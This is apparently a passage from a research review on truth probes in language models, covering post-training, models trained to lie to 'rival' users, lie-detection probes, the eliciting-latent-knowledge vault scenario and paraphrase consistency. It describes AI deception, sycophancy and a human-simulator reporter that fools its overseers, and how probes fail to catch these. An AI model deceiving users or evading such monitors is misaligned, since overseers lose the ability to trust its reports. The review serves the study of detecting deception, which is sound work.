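$$\frac{1 - 0.09}{1 + 0.09} \approx 0.83$$

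and the two probes will rank most statements alike. Across pairs of test sets, the weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%.

A direction that classifies every case correctly may not correspond to anything the network uses. Suppose factual statements vary only along a first coordinate and sycophantic answers only along a second. A probe trained on both could learn the direction (1, 1) and classify every case correctly, even if no part of the network combines the two coordinates. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be such a combination.

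A steering experiment in Llama-8B supports the suggestion. The researchers used 1,024 factual questions and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer exceeded that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along directions specific to one kind of statement increased this gap by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are tiny, multiplying the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.05 and 0.93. The improvements came mainly on questions where the model already favoured the correct answer.

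### Layer, task and instruction

The comparison between base and tuned models also depends on which layer researchers probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes at every layer of four tuned models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, probes trained on statements about cities were nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, however, their AUROC on negated versions was close to zero, meaning that they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones, like the probe in the Paris example. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negations well.

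Poulis and colleagues separated the truth direction that reverses under negation from the general direction, which does not. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction dominated. They conclude that the pair of directions in *Truth is universal*, which came from layer 12, reflects a transition in the network's processing rather than a fixed property of how it represents truth.

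Du and colleagues also took their Llama directions from layer 12, and none of the six sets in their transfer tests consisted of negated statements. Some of what survived post-training may therefore be the association between subject and object. Repeating the comparison at later layers, with affirmative and negated statements mixed, would show whether the general direction survives equally well.

How well true and false statements separate also depends on the task. Arithmetic statements separated only in later layers, and probes became less accurate as the number of steps grew. A probe trained on two-city statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" had an AUROC of only 0.57 on five-city lists. A probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82, so the activations did contain some information about which counts were right, but not along the direction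 that worked for two cities.

A short instruction can change the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with prompts that first asked whether the statement was correct. For simple factual statements, the two directions were almost at right angles in many layers. Ordinary cosine similarity can exaggerate such differences, but performance also dropped sharply at some layers when they applied a probe from one kind of prompt to the other.

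The instruction also helped probes trained on two-step arithmetic generalize to factual statements. They generalized weakly without it, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. Asking for a judgement seems to make the network represent different kinds of truth more similarly. A chat model that is simply answering a user has not been asked for a judgement, so a probe fitted on prompts that ask for one may not work on its ordinary replies.

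The models in this study had 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. The researchers also read only the last token of each prompt. Longer statements were harder, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of extra steps from that of length.

### Readable information and the model's answers

Levinstein and Herrmann call a pattern in a model's activations a representation of truth only if it gives accurate readings and the model uses it in its task. To show why accuracy isn't enough, they give the example of an uncle who is always wrong about which way a stock will move. Someone could make accurate forecasts by reversing his tips, but those forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he buys stocks based on the original tips. A probe can likewise extract accurate labels from activations that the model uses in some other way, or not at all.

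Steering tests whether a model uses a direction to produce its output, and the results depend heavily on the task. Marks and Tegmark steered the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model along a direction that one kind of probe had found in statements about cities and their negations. This closed 85% of the gap between the model's verdicts on false and on true statements. A direction found by logistic regression on the same data closed only 33%, although both kinds of probe classified the statements about equally well.

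A direction can also steer verdicts without being a good measure of truth. Marks and Tegmark computed one from text that contained no factual claims, where the last token was either the model's most likely choice or its hundredth most likely. This direction was a poor truth probe, and it did worse than chance on datasets where true statements were unlikely text. Steering with it still closed 70% of the gap. The steering test used Spanish translations, for which truth and likelihood were almost perfectly correlated, so the steering may have worked by changing how likely the statement seemed.

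In these experiments and in Du and colleagues' work, the model only had to judge whether a statement was true or false. In Ying and colleagues' steering experiment, it had to answer a question, and steering had close to zero effect. The methods and steering strengths differed, so the effect sizes aren't directly comparable. But a direction that controls how a model judges other people's statements may have little influence on what the model itself asserts.

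In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models adopt personas with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 replies. Many of the eight published lie-detection probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, especially when the right and wrong answers came from the same persona. The probes may have learned to detect a deceptive setting as much as a false statement.

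*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, using their written reasoning as evidence of their beliefs. Probes that had done well when a prompt told models to lie were much less accurate on these models. The best detector was a language model that read the written reasoning, with an accuracy of 0.82 averaged over true and false statements, partly because Cooney chose models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning. A truth direction that survives ordinary post-training may therefore be much less useful if training has rewarded falsehoods more directly.

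The most reasonable reading of the calibration results is still that post-training changes how a model reports information more than it removes that information. Huang and colleagues found a large rise in calibration error after post-training for Llama-3.1-8B, the same base model in which Du and colleagues found the truth direction almost unchanged. If tuning had erased the difference between true and false statements, the base model's probe should have failed on the tuned model. Adjusting the temperature or mixing in base weights partly repairs calibration, which also supports this reading.

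The two sets of questions were very different, though. Du and colleagues applied their probes to statements about well-known cities and animals, while much of the miscalibration came from obscure trivia that the model may never have learned. A direct test would take a tuned model's confident wrong answers, rewrite them as statements, and check whether the base model's truth direction marks them as false. If it marked them as false, the model would have had the information and failed to report it. If it marked them as true, the model may have been mistaken, or the probe may not work on harder facts.

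Finding that a truth direction survives preference tuning, or that it doesn't, would not settle whether the model tracks truth or approval. A model that tracks either one needs to distinguish true from false statements, so the direction's survival does little to show which one it tracks. Testing whether the model's answers still depend on that direction when a user wants to hear something false would be more informative.

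## When labels cannot separate truth from the expected answer

Researchers train and test a truth probe on statements they have labelled true or false. If every true statement in the set is also the one people expect to hear, the labels fit truth and expectation equally well, so the probe could be measuring either. Adding more statements of the same kind doesn't help, just as adding ordinary trivia questions wouldn't change the likelihood ratio between truth-tracking and approval-tracking.

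### A game with allies and rivals

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which the true answer and the expected answer sometimes differ. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, for example by stating that an access flag is set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In training, it gained 1 point for a true answer to an ally and 1.5 for a false answer to a rival, and lost 1 point for a false answer to an ally and 2 for a true answer to a rival. The prompt also assigns a random letter to each value, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting which letter the model is about to print.

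The table shows the four possible trials, with the scores that two idealised probes would give them.

| Speaker | Secret bit | Expected answer | Score from a probe that follows the bit | Score from a probe that follows the expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | low | low |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | high | high |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | low | high |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | high | low |

On ally trials, the bit and the expected answer are always the same, so training a probe to predict the bit produces the same probe as training it to predict the expected answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

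On rival trials, the labels are opposites. Let $s_1$ and $s_0$ be the probe's scores on randomly chosen rival trials where the bit is 1 and 0. As a truth probe, its AUROC is the probability that $s_1$ is higher. As a probe for the expected answer, its AUROC is the probability that $s_0$ is higher, because rivals should hear "1" when the bit is 0. With ties counted as half,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{expected}} = P(s_0 > s_1) = 1 - P(s_1 > s_0) = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

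The scores for truth and for the expected answer always sum to one, whatever the model has learned, so a very low score for truth is also a very high score for the expected answer.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on the game three times, and each time the model lied to rivals on every test trial. At the final layer, a probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the bit on rival trials. A probe fitted on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations. The table compares these results with those of other models trained on the game.

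| Model | False answers to rivals | AUROC for the bit, fitted on allies | AUROC for the bit, fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, larger training steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original training recipe | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The 1.000 shows that the bit was still present in Gemma in a form that a linear probe could use, although a researcher who saw only the 0.006 might conclude that Gemma had learned to hide or erase the truth. The models in the bottom two rows gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so about half of those answers were false. These models hadn't learned to reverse the bit, and the probes fitted on allies still ranked most of their rival trials correctly.

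The comparison is limited because the mixed probe was trained on about 700 examples and the ally probe on only about 350. The mixed probe also had the correct labels for rival trials, which someone monitoring a model not yet caught lying wouldn't have. Jayabahu didn't keep the mixed probe's scores on new ally trials, so the results don't confirm that one probe works for both kinds of speaker.

The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be detecting a retained copy of the input rather than a conclusion the model reached. To test this, Jayabahu wrote prompts from which the model had to infer the bit. In one, two queues have 74 and 21 items, and the bit is 1 if the first queue is shorter. In a version of Gemma with instructions to deceive rivals, the mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and later rose to 1.000. A stated bit was readable by layer 4, so the delay is evidence against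 simple copying. But no model lied reliably in this version of the game. In one Gemma run, the model lied on 54.5% of trials with rivals and gave the right answer on only 73.3% of trials with allies.

Perfect aliasing may also explain why probes trained on ordinary truths did little better than chance on chat models' sycophantic answers. The model agreed with an expert in both the sycophantic and the honest cases, so a probe that measured the expected answer would also score near chance. Post-training may have changed how the model represents its own answers, or the probe may have partly measured acceptability from the start. Jayabahu's experiment shows that the second explanation is possible but doesn't test it on sycophancy.

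### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often compare prompts or training stages by fitting a new probe to each one. The results can differ because the model's activations changed or because the probe did. Jayabahu separated these effects by giving Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, using one as the reference and the other 14 as test cases. The model's weights stayed the same.

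When Jayabahu fitted a new probe on the ally trials for each wording, the AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, fitted on the reference wording and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. The largest gap came from a wording on which both probes classified every new ally trial correctly, so accuracy on those trials could not have distinguished them. On the rival trials for that wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986.

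A refitted probe is sometimes a better choice than a frozen one. Probes fitted on stated bits and then frozen scored as low as 0.282 on inferred bits, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both, as Du and colleagues did when comparing base and tuned models. Their two kinds of probe mostly agreed, but they were tested only on simple statements for which truth and the expected answer coincide.

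### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid the problem by training a probe without truth labels. They relied instead on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each one, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.

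The probe then gives each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training minimises the average of

$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. The second stops the probe from giving 50% to everything. Probabilities of 90% and 10% give a loss of 0.01, 50% and 50% give 0.25, and 90% and 80% give 1.13. The loss is the same if "true" and "false" swap places, so Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test set.

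Across ten sets of questions and five models, the method was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correctly answered questions affected the model in much the same way, so the unusual prompt may have confused it without leading it to imitate false answers. This makes the result weaker evidence that the method follows the truth when the model's answers don't.

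Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, and let $h$ be 1 if the question has it and 0 if it doesn't. Now set $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. The probabilities sum to one and the smaller of them is zero, so the loss is

$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min(h, 1-h)^2 = 0$$

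The theorem shows that such probes have the lowest possible loss, even though the property could be whether the question has an even number of letters. It does not show that training finds these probes, or that a linear probe could compute them from a real model's activations. The probe that training finds depends on which features are most prominent in the activations.

The experiments show that contrast-consistent search can find prominent features other than truth. Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each review prompt. Contrast-consistent search then classified the reviews no better than chance on average, and many of its probes learned to distinguish the two words perfectly.

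In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated what Alice thought of the review. The probes mostly learned Alice's opinion. This doesn't prove that the model represented her beliefs, because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, the probes may only have detected whether "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. The prompt also made Alice's opinion the natural one to repeat, so it was the expected answer. A probe trained with labels still classified the reviews well, so the activations had kept the relevant information.

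Another experiment avoided the repeated word. The model had to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt showed Alice, who dislikes capitalism, giving wrong answers whenever the topic was a company. Alice gave no opinion on the test question. Almost half of the probes still predicted the wrong answer she would have given for texts about companies, although they did well on other topics. These probes differed from the accurate ones only in their random starting weights. Other unsupervised methods were more accurate on this test.

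Later methods have a similar weakness. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of these methods on the base model Llama 3.1 8B. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by over 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. On political statements, nearly all the methods followed the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts, even when the prompt asked about the facts.

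*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes removing distracting features by grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately. Canavan and colleagues tried this on some of their tests and concluded that it didn't change their overall findings. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels that are logically consistent and easy to predict from one another. When the "better" poem in each pair was defined as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. That test was designed to be impossible, but it shows that consistency can recover only concepts that are already prominent in the model.

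### The vault and the human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, use an imaginary vault to illustrate the general problem. An AI system protects a diamond by controlling the vault's defences, and the owners watch the diamond through a camera. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a sequence of actions. The system carries out actions whose forecasts look good to people. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a false picture of it. The predictor must in some way represent the tampering to forecast that picture correctly.

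The owners therefore train a reporter, an added output that answers questions about the predictor's internal state, such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases they understand, so they use scenes in which any theft or tampering is obvious. Two different kinds of reporter would do perfectly on those scenes. One is the direct translator, which puts what the predictor represents into human terms, and the other is the human simulator, which gives the answer a person would believe after watching the video.

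| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| A thief took it openly | Empty pedestal | "Stolen" | "Stolen" |
| A thief took it and faked the video | Diamond | "Stolen" | "Safe" |

Training includes only cases like the first two rows, where both reporters have the same loss. If the people who label the scenes make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them. Friedl and colleagues make much the same argument formally, in theorems that compare an honest agent with an evaluation simulator.

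Training might produce the direct translator, because the predictor already computes what is happening, and translating that may be easier than also modelling a person's reasoning. Christiano and colleagues consider this plausible, but they want a method that works even in the worst case. Translation could also be hard, because the predictor might store what is at each point in space, while the owners think in terms of "inside the vault" and "in the thief's bag". The argument shows that a human simulator could have a good training record, but not how often training would produce one.

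The vault is harder than Jayabahu's game because nobody can label the faked video correctly if it fools everyone who could check it. In the game, Jayabahu knew the bit on rival trials and could add those trials to the training set.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for treating a pattern in a model's activations as a belief. A pattern can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. The table lists the standards alongside findings from the experiments above.

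| Standard | What it requires | A finding that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are right on questions the model should be able to answer | A refitted probe was right on every new ally trial, but had an AUROC of 0.080 on rival trials |
| Coherence | The readings obey logic and stay the same when only the wording changes | Probes that learned Alice's opinion also gave a statement and its negation opposite verdicts |
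| Uniformity | The same way of reading the activations works across subjects | Probes for stated bits fell as low as 0.282 on inferred bits |
| Use | The model uses the pattern, in the way it would use a belief, to produce its output | Marks and Tegmark's steering changed a model's verdicts on simple statements |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why a model does its tasks well. But a test of accuracy needs settled answers, so it can't include claims such as "humans have free will". On settled questions, true claims usually share other properties, such as being believed by most people in the West, so the test does little to show whether a model tracks truth or accepted opinion.

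A model's coherence can be tested without knowing the correct answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model shouldn't be confident both that it is even and that it is odd. However, a model whose opinions are consistent but false can also pass this test.

If a probe meets the uniformity standard, researchers could apply it to subjects where they have no answers. Under this standard, a direction that means "true" in one subject and "false" in another counts as two ways of reading the model. The ally-fitted probe for Gemma fails the standard because researchers would have to reverse it for rivals. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as partly a practical requirement, because a model could track truth in a piecemeal way that is hard for people to read.

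For simple statements, Marks and Tegmark's truth direction does fairly well on all four standards. But a model's representation of what educated people accept could also be accurate, mostly coherent, applied across subjects and used to choose answers. Meeting the standards on uncontroversial questions would make it reasonable to speak of something like a belief, but it would not show that the belief follows the facts where accepted opinion is wrong.

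### Cases where the labels differ

One way to separate the candidate labels is to test probes on cases where they disagree. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, did this with two labels, whether an answer is correct and whether the model judges it correct. Four tuned models answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors, eight times each. Lu kept one right and one wrong answer per question and asked the model in a separate turn whether each was correct. The informative cases were right answers that the model confidently rejected and wrong answers that it confidently endorsed.

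Lu fitted probes on one subject, using only correctness labels, and tested them on the other. In all eight comparisons, the probes tended to rank endorsed wrong answers above rejected right ones, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874 for endorsement. Correctness and endorsement are opposites in these cases, as they are on rival trials, so the same probes had AUROCs of only 0.126 to 0.433 for correctness.

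This is a bigger problem for detecting errors than for detecting lies. If a model believes a wrong answer, a probe for its beliefs should mark that answer as true. However, the model's judgement is itself an output, and Lu notes that it may reflect familiarity or fluency. The questions were also ones the model answered correctly only some of the time, so they don't show how common such conflicts are in ordinary use.

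Disagreement tests assume that researchers know the right answer in the cases that matter and have thought of what a probe might track instead of truth. A probe could pass Lu's test and still track what a user wants to hear, because no user in the experiment expressed a view. The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues wrote their report, later ran a prize for solutions to the vault problem. One proposal in its *ELK prize results* uses pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. Researchers then don't need to label each world, but a reporter could also earn the reward by responding to some other hidden difference between them.

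### From easy questions to hard ones

Another reply is to train probes on questions whose answers people can check, and hope that the probes also work on harder questions. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tests this with models trained to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". For example, when the prompt for an addition problem contains "Bob", the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is too high by one.

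Probes were trained on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the AUROC gap between a probe that predicts Bob's wrong answers and one that predicts Alice's right ones. When the training questions were easy and Bob's questions were hard, it recovered 75%, for an average AUROC of about 0.79. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the prompts together.

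These results are much better than Jayabahu's 0.006, mostly because of the choice of layer. Mallen and colleagues usually probed a middle layer and found that probes became less predictable in later layers. Jayabahu's ally-fitted probes also reached 1.000 at earlier layers in the models where they failed at the final one. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer where a probe's accuracy on the training distribution was nearly as high as at its best layer. This rule requires no labels for Bob.

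The method still assumes that the model computes the truth when it gives a false answer. Training encouraged these models to do so, because they had to answer Alice correctly, and Jayabahu's game requires the bit for every speaker. Training that teaches a model only what raters approve of might give it less incentive to compute the truth where no rater could check it.

Success also varies by task. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on simple number comparisons and used it to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. Its AUROC was 0.87 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 but 0.67 in the 8-billion-parameter version. On the political statements, the same kind of probe followed political leaning more than fact.

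### Changing the activations

Causal tests address whether the model uses the information that a probe finds. Jayabahu used the direction from the mixed probe to steer the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, and made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. Steering had more effect in an instructed model. On trials where the bit was 1, the mixed probe's direction varied the share of truthful answers to rivals from 37% to 52%, while the ally probe's direction varied it from 16% to 93%. The mixed probe's direction was therefore less effective than the ally probe's at changing answers, although it was better for reading the truth.

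*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports a similar split within one model. Inserting a different belief into the activations changed the model's recommendations, while inserting a random vector barely changed them. In the upper layers, a probe could still read the belief, but changing it there no longer changed the recommendations.

An intervention can fail even if the model uses the information, because the model may rely on another copy of it or the change may be too small. Steering Qwen2.5-14B more strongly raised the share of truthful answers to 56.9% on trials where the bit was 1. A successful intervention is ambiguous too. Jayabahu added the same vector on every trial, which could have pushed the model towards answering "1" without changing how it represented the bit.

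The effect of steering can also depend on the conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), steering along a factuality direction made the model more likely to treat claims as factual when there was no earlier conversation. After a conversation about chakras, the same steering had the opposite effect on questions about chakras. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, steering along the direction specific to sycophantic answers weakened the model's preference for correct answers more than steering along the general truth direction did. Causal tests therefore assume that an intervention changes the intended feature and keeps the same meaning in the situation being studied.

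Even a clean causal result would leave a question open, because a model can use the truth to say something false. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that more true beliefs would help a model whether its goal is to deceive or to inform. To lie reliably in Jayabahu's game, a model has to use the bit. If researchers changed its representation of the bit from 0 to 1, its answer to a rival should change from "1" to "0", and the new answer would still be a lie about the bit as the model represents it.

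## Consistency across paraphrases

Calibration tests need an answer key, which limits what they can show about questions where the accepted answer may be wrong. Researchers can test consistency without an answer key. The capital of Australia doesn't depend on how the question is worded, so a model whose answers follow the facts should give the same answer to every wording. If it names two different cities, at least one answer is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

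Systematic testing of consistency across paraphrases goes back to Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), who found in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* that models often answered paraphrased factual queries inconsistently. (Burns and colleagues' probe used a related idea, that a statement and its negation can't both be true.) In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) reworded each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions five ways and gave them to 34 models. Scores fell significantly, but the models' ranking stayed fairly stable.

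### How often answers change with the wording

Average scores can hide changes on individual questions. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) looked for these changes in questions that models had to answer in their own words. The questions came from two factual tests, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH-500. The 13 models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

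GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases. The researchers discarded any that stayed too close to the original wording or failed either of two automatic checks of meaning. Human annotators agreed with the checks on 92–98% of the pairs they reviewed. The models answered with deterministic decoding, so random sampling couldn't explain changes in their answers.

Accuracy usually changed by less than five points when each question was scored by its most common grade across all wordings instead of its grade on the original wording. But the two grades differed on up to 23% of questions. For Qwen3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, they differed on 23.1% of questions, but accuracy was 16.9% either way because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. Up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting grades.

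The factual tests had a third grade for questions the model didn't attempt, and many of these conflicts were between a wrong answer and a refusal. Qwen3 1.7B gave conflicting results on 47.2% of SimpleQA sets, but only 2.4% of its sets contained any right answer, so at least 44.8% mixed wrong answers with refusals. Rewording a question affected whether the model guessed much more than it affected whether the model was right.

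The results on TruthfulQA, which is built around misconceptions, are more informative.

| Model | Right on the original wording | Right on at least one wording | Right on every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | 47.8% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 72.2% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.2% | 75.5% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 81.8% | 87.6% | 69.8% |

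Faghih and colleagues treat a right answer to at least one wording of a question as a sign that the model has the knowledge, since a random guess would rarely name the right city or number. That argument is weaker for misconceptions, where there may be only two plausible answers. A model that gave the true answer 20% of the time, independently for each wording, would have an 87% chance of being right on at least one of nine wordings.

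To try to recover the hidden knowledge, they asked seven models to paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it, and six became more accurate. But GPT-3.5 Turbo was mostly attempting more questions. Its right answers rose only from 9.2% to 12.3% of questions, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%.

### What inconsistency can rule out

If a share $c$ of paraphrase sets contains conflicting grades, none of those sets can be wholly right:

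$$\text{share of sets wholly right} \le 1 - c$$

The highest conflict rate in the main results was 47.55%, for Qwen3 0.6B on GSM8K, so at most 52.45% of its sets could be entirely correct. The paper's appendix gives two figures for the actual share, 46.1% and 22.2%. Both are below the limit, but they can't both be right. The table with the lower figure implies a conflict rate of about 65%, so the reported 47.55% may be too low.

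Only one numerical answer to a problem can be right, so the share of wordings a model gets right can't exceed the share that received its most common answer. For Qwen3 0.6B on GSM8K, the most common answer covered 66.7% of wordings on average, and accuracy was 58.3%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MATH-500, it covered 69.3%, but accuracy was only 43.3%.

Agreement across paraphrases doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy. Eight identical answers to eight wordings can all be false, just as a model's confident errors often recur when researchers sample it again. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 mini received its most common grade on 93.9% of wordings on average, but only 15.2% of its answers were right. Qwen2.5 7B scored even higher on this measure of consistency, at 98.2%, because it declined to answer about 97% of the time.

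### Greater stability after tuning

Faghih and colleagues didn't compare base models with their tuned versions. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, did, although they used probes and didn't paraphrase anything. Their measure is the share of other statements $x$ that leave the model's belief in a statement $P$ intact:

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of statements } x \text{ with } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of statements } x}$$

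The count covers every other statement in the test set that the model doesn't reject, and $t$ is the threshold for belief. Suppose $P$ is "Oslo is in Norway", $t$ is 0.5, and the probability of $P$ given each of four other statements is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. Three of the four exceed $t$, so the stability of $P$ is 0.75.

To estimate these probabilities, the researchers trained a probe to classify statements as true, false or neither, with statements about made-up names as the third class. They then trained another probe on sentences of the form "Given $x$, $P$". The statements covered the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Across 12 tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the median stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words.

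Pairing each tuned model with its base model gave 36 comparisons across the three subjects. The tuned model was more stable in 28 of these comparisons (77.8%), counting only statements that both versions believed. The size of the difference varied a lot, and the base model was more stable in some comparisons.

This seems to conflict with the calibration results, in which tuned models from some of the same families were much worse than their base models. But a narrower distribution can produce both effects. Suppose a calibrated base model gives its answer 70% and the only alternative 30%. Two independent samples agree with probability

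$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

If tuning sharpens the split to 89 to 11, as in the earlier example, two samples agree 80% of the time. The favoured answer is still right on only 70% of these questions, so the model has become more consistent and more overconfident but no more accurate.

With deterministic decoding, sharpening alone doesn't make answers more consistent, because it doesn't change the top answer. Consistency rises only if tuning increases the favoured answer's lead by more than it increases the effect of rewording. Dies and colleagues didn't test whether either process explains their result. Their method also sets a separate threshold for each model, at the lowest probability of "true" among the statements the probe counts as believed. In the Oslo example, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 would raise stability from 0.75 to 1 with no change in the probabilities.

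A statement counts as a belief based on the probe's output, whether or not it is true, so false beliefs can also score highly. The researchers point out that a wrong judgement that resisted all counterevidence would be very stable but unreliable.

### Irrelevant context as a test

Consistency can still help predict which answers are right. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) kept the question unchanged and added a sentence on the same topic before it. For example, they put a remark about tourists visiting a castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They sampled 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and measured how much the two distributions differed. Their score, cross-contextual consistency, is 1 when the distributions match and falls towards 0 as the difference grows.

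The table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, averaged over 16 models. "Repetition" is agreement between samples from the unchanged prompt.

| Test | Added context | Repetition | Paraphrases | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| MMLU statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |
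| FActScore (long factual texts) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| SimpleQA | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |

Added context did best on every test, but it beat asking the same question again by only 0.015 to 0.079. Paraphrasing always did slightly worse than asking the same question again, possibly because some paraphrases changed the meaning. Stated confidence was close to chance.

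The gap in calibration was larger on SimpleQA, where the ECE was 0.166 for added context, 0.411 for paraphrases and 0.778 for stated confidence. But most models get most SimpleQA questions wrong, so any method that gives lower confidence scores will look better calibrated there.

All four methods did badly on the statistics questions. Wu and colleagues found that on many of these questions, models were usually wrong but hardly changed their answers. They attribute such errors to strong false assumptions or common misconceptions that the models share. Consistency is therefore least useful where a model has learned a popular mistake, which is also where the true answer is most likely to differ from the one people approve of.

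### Opinions and pushback

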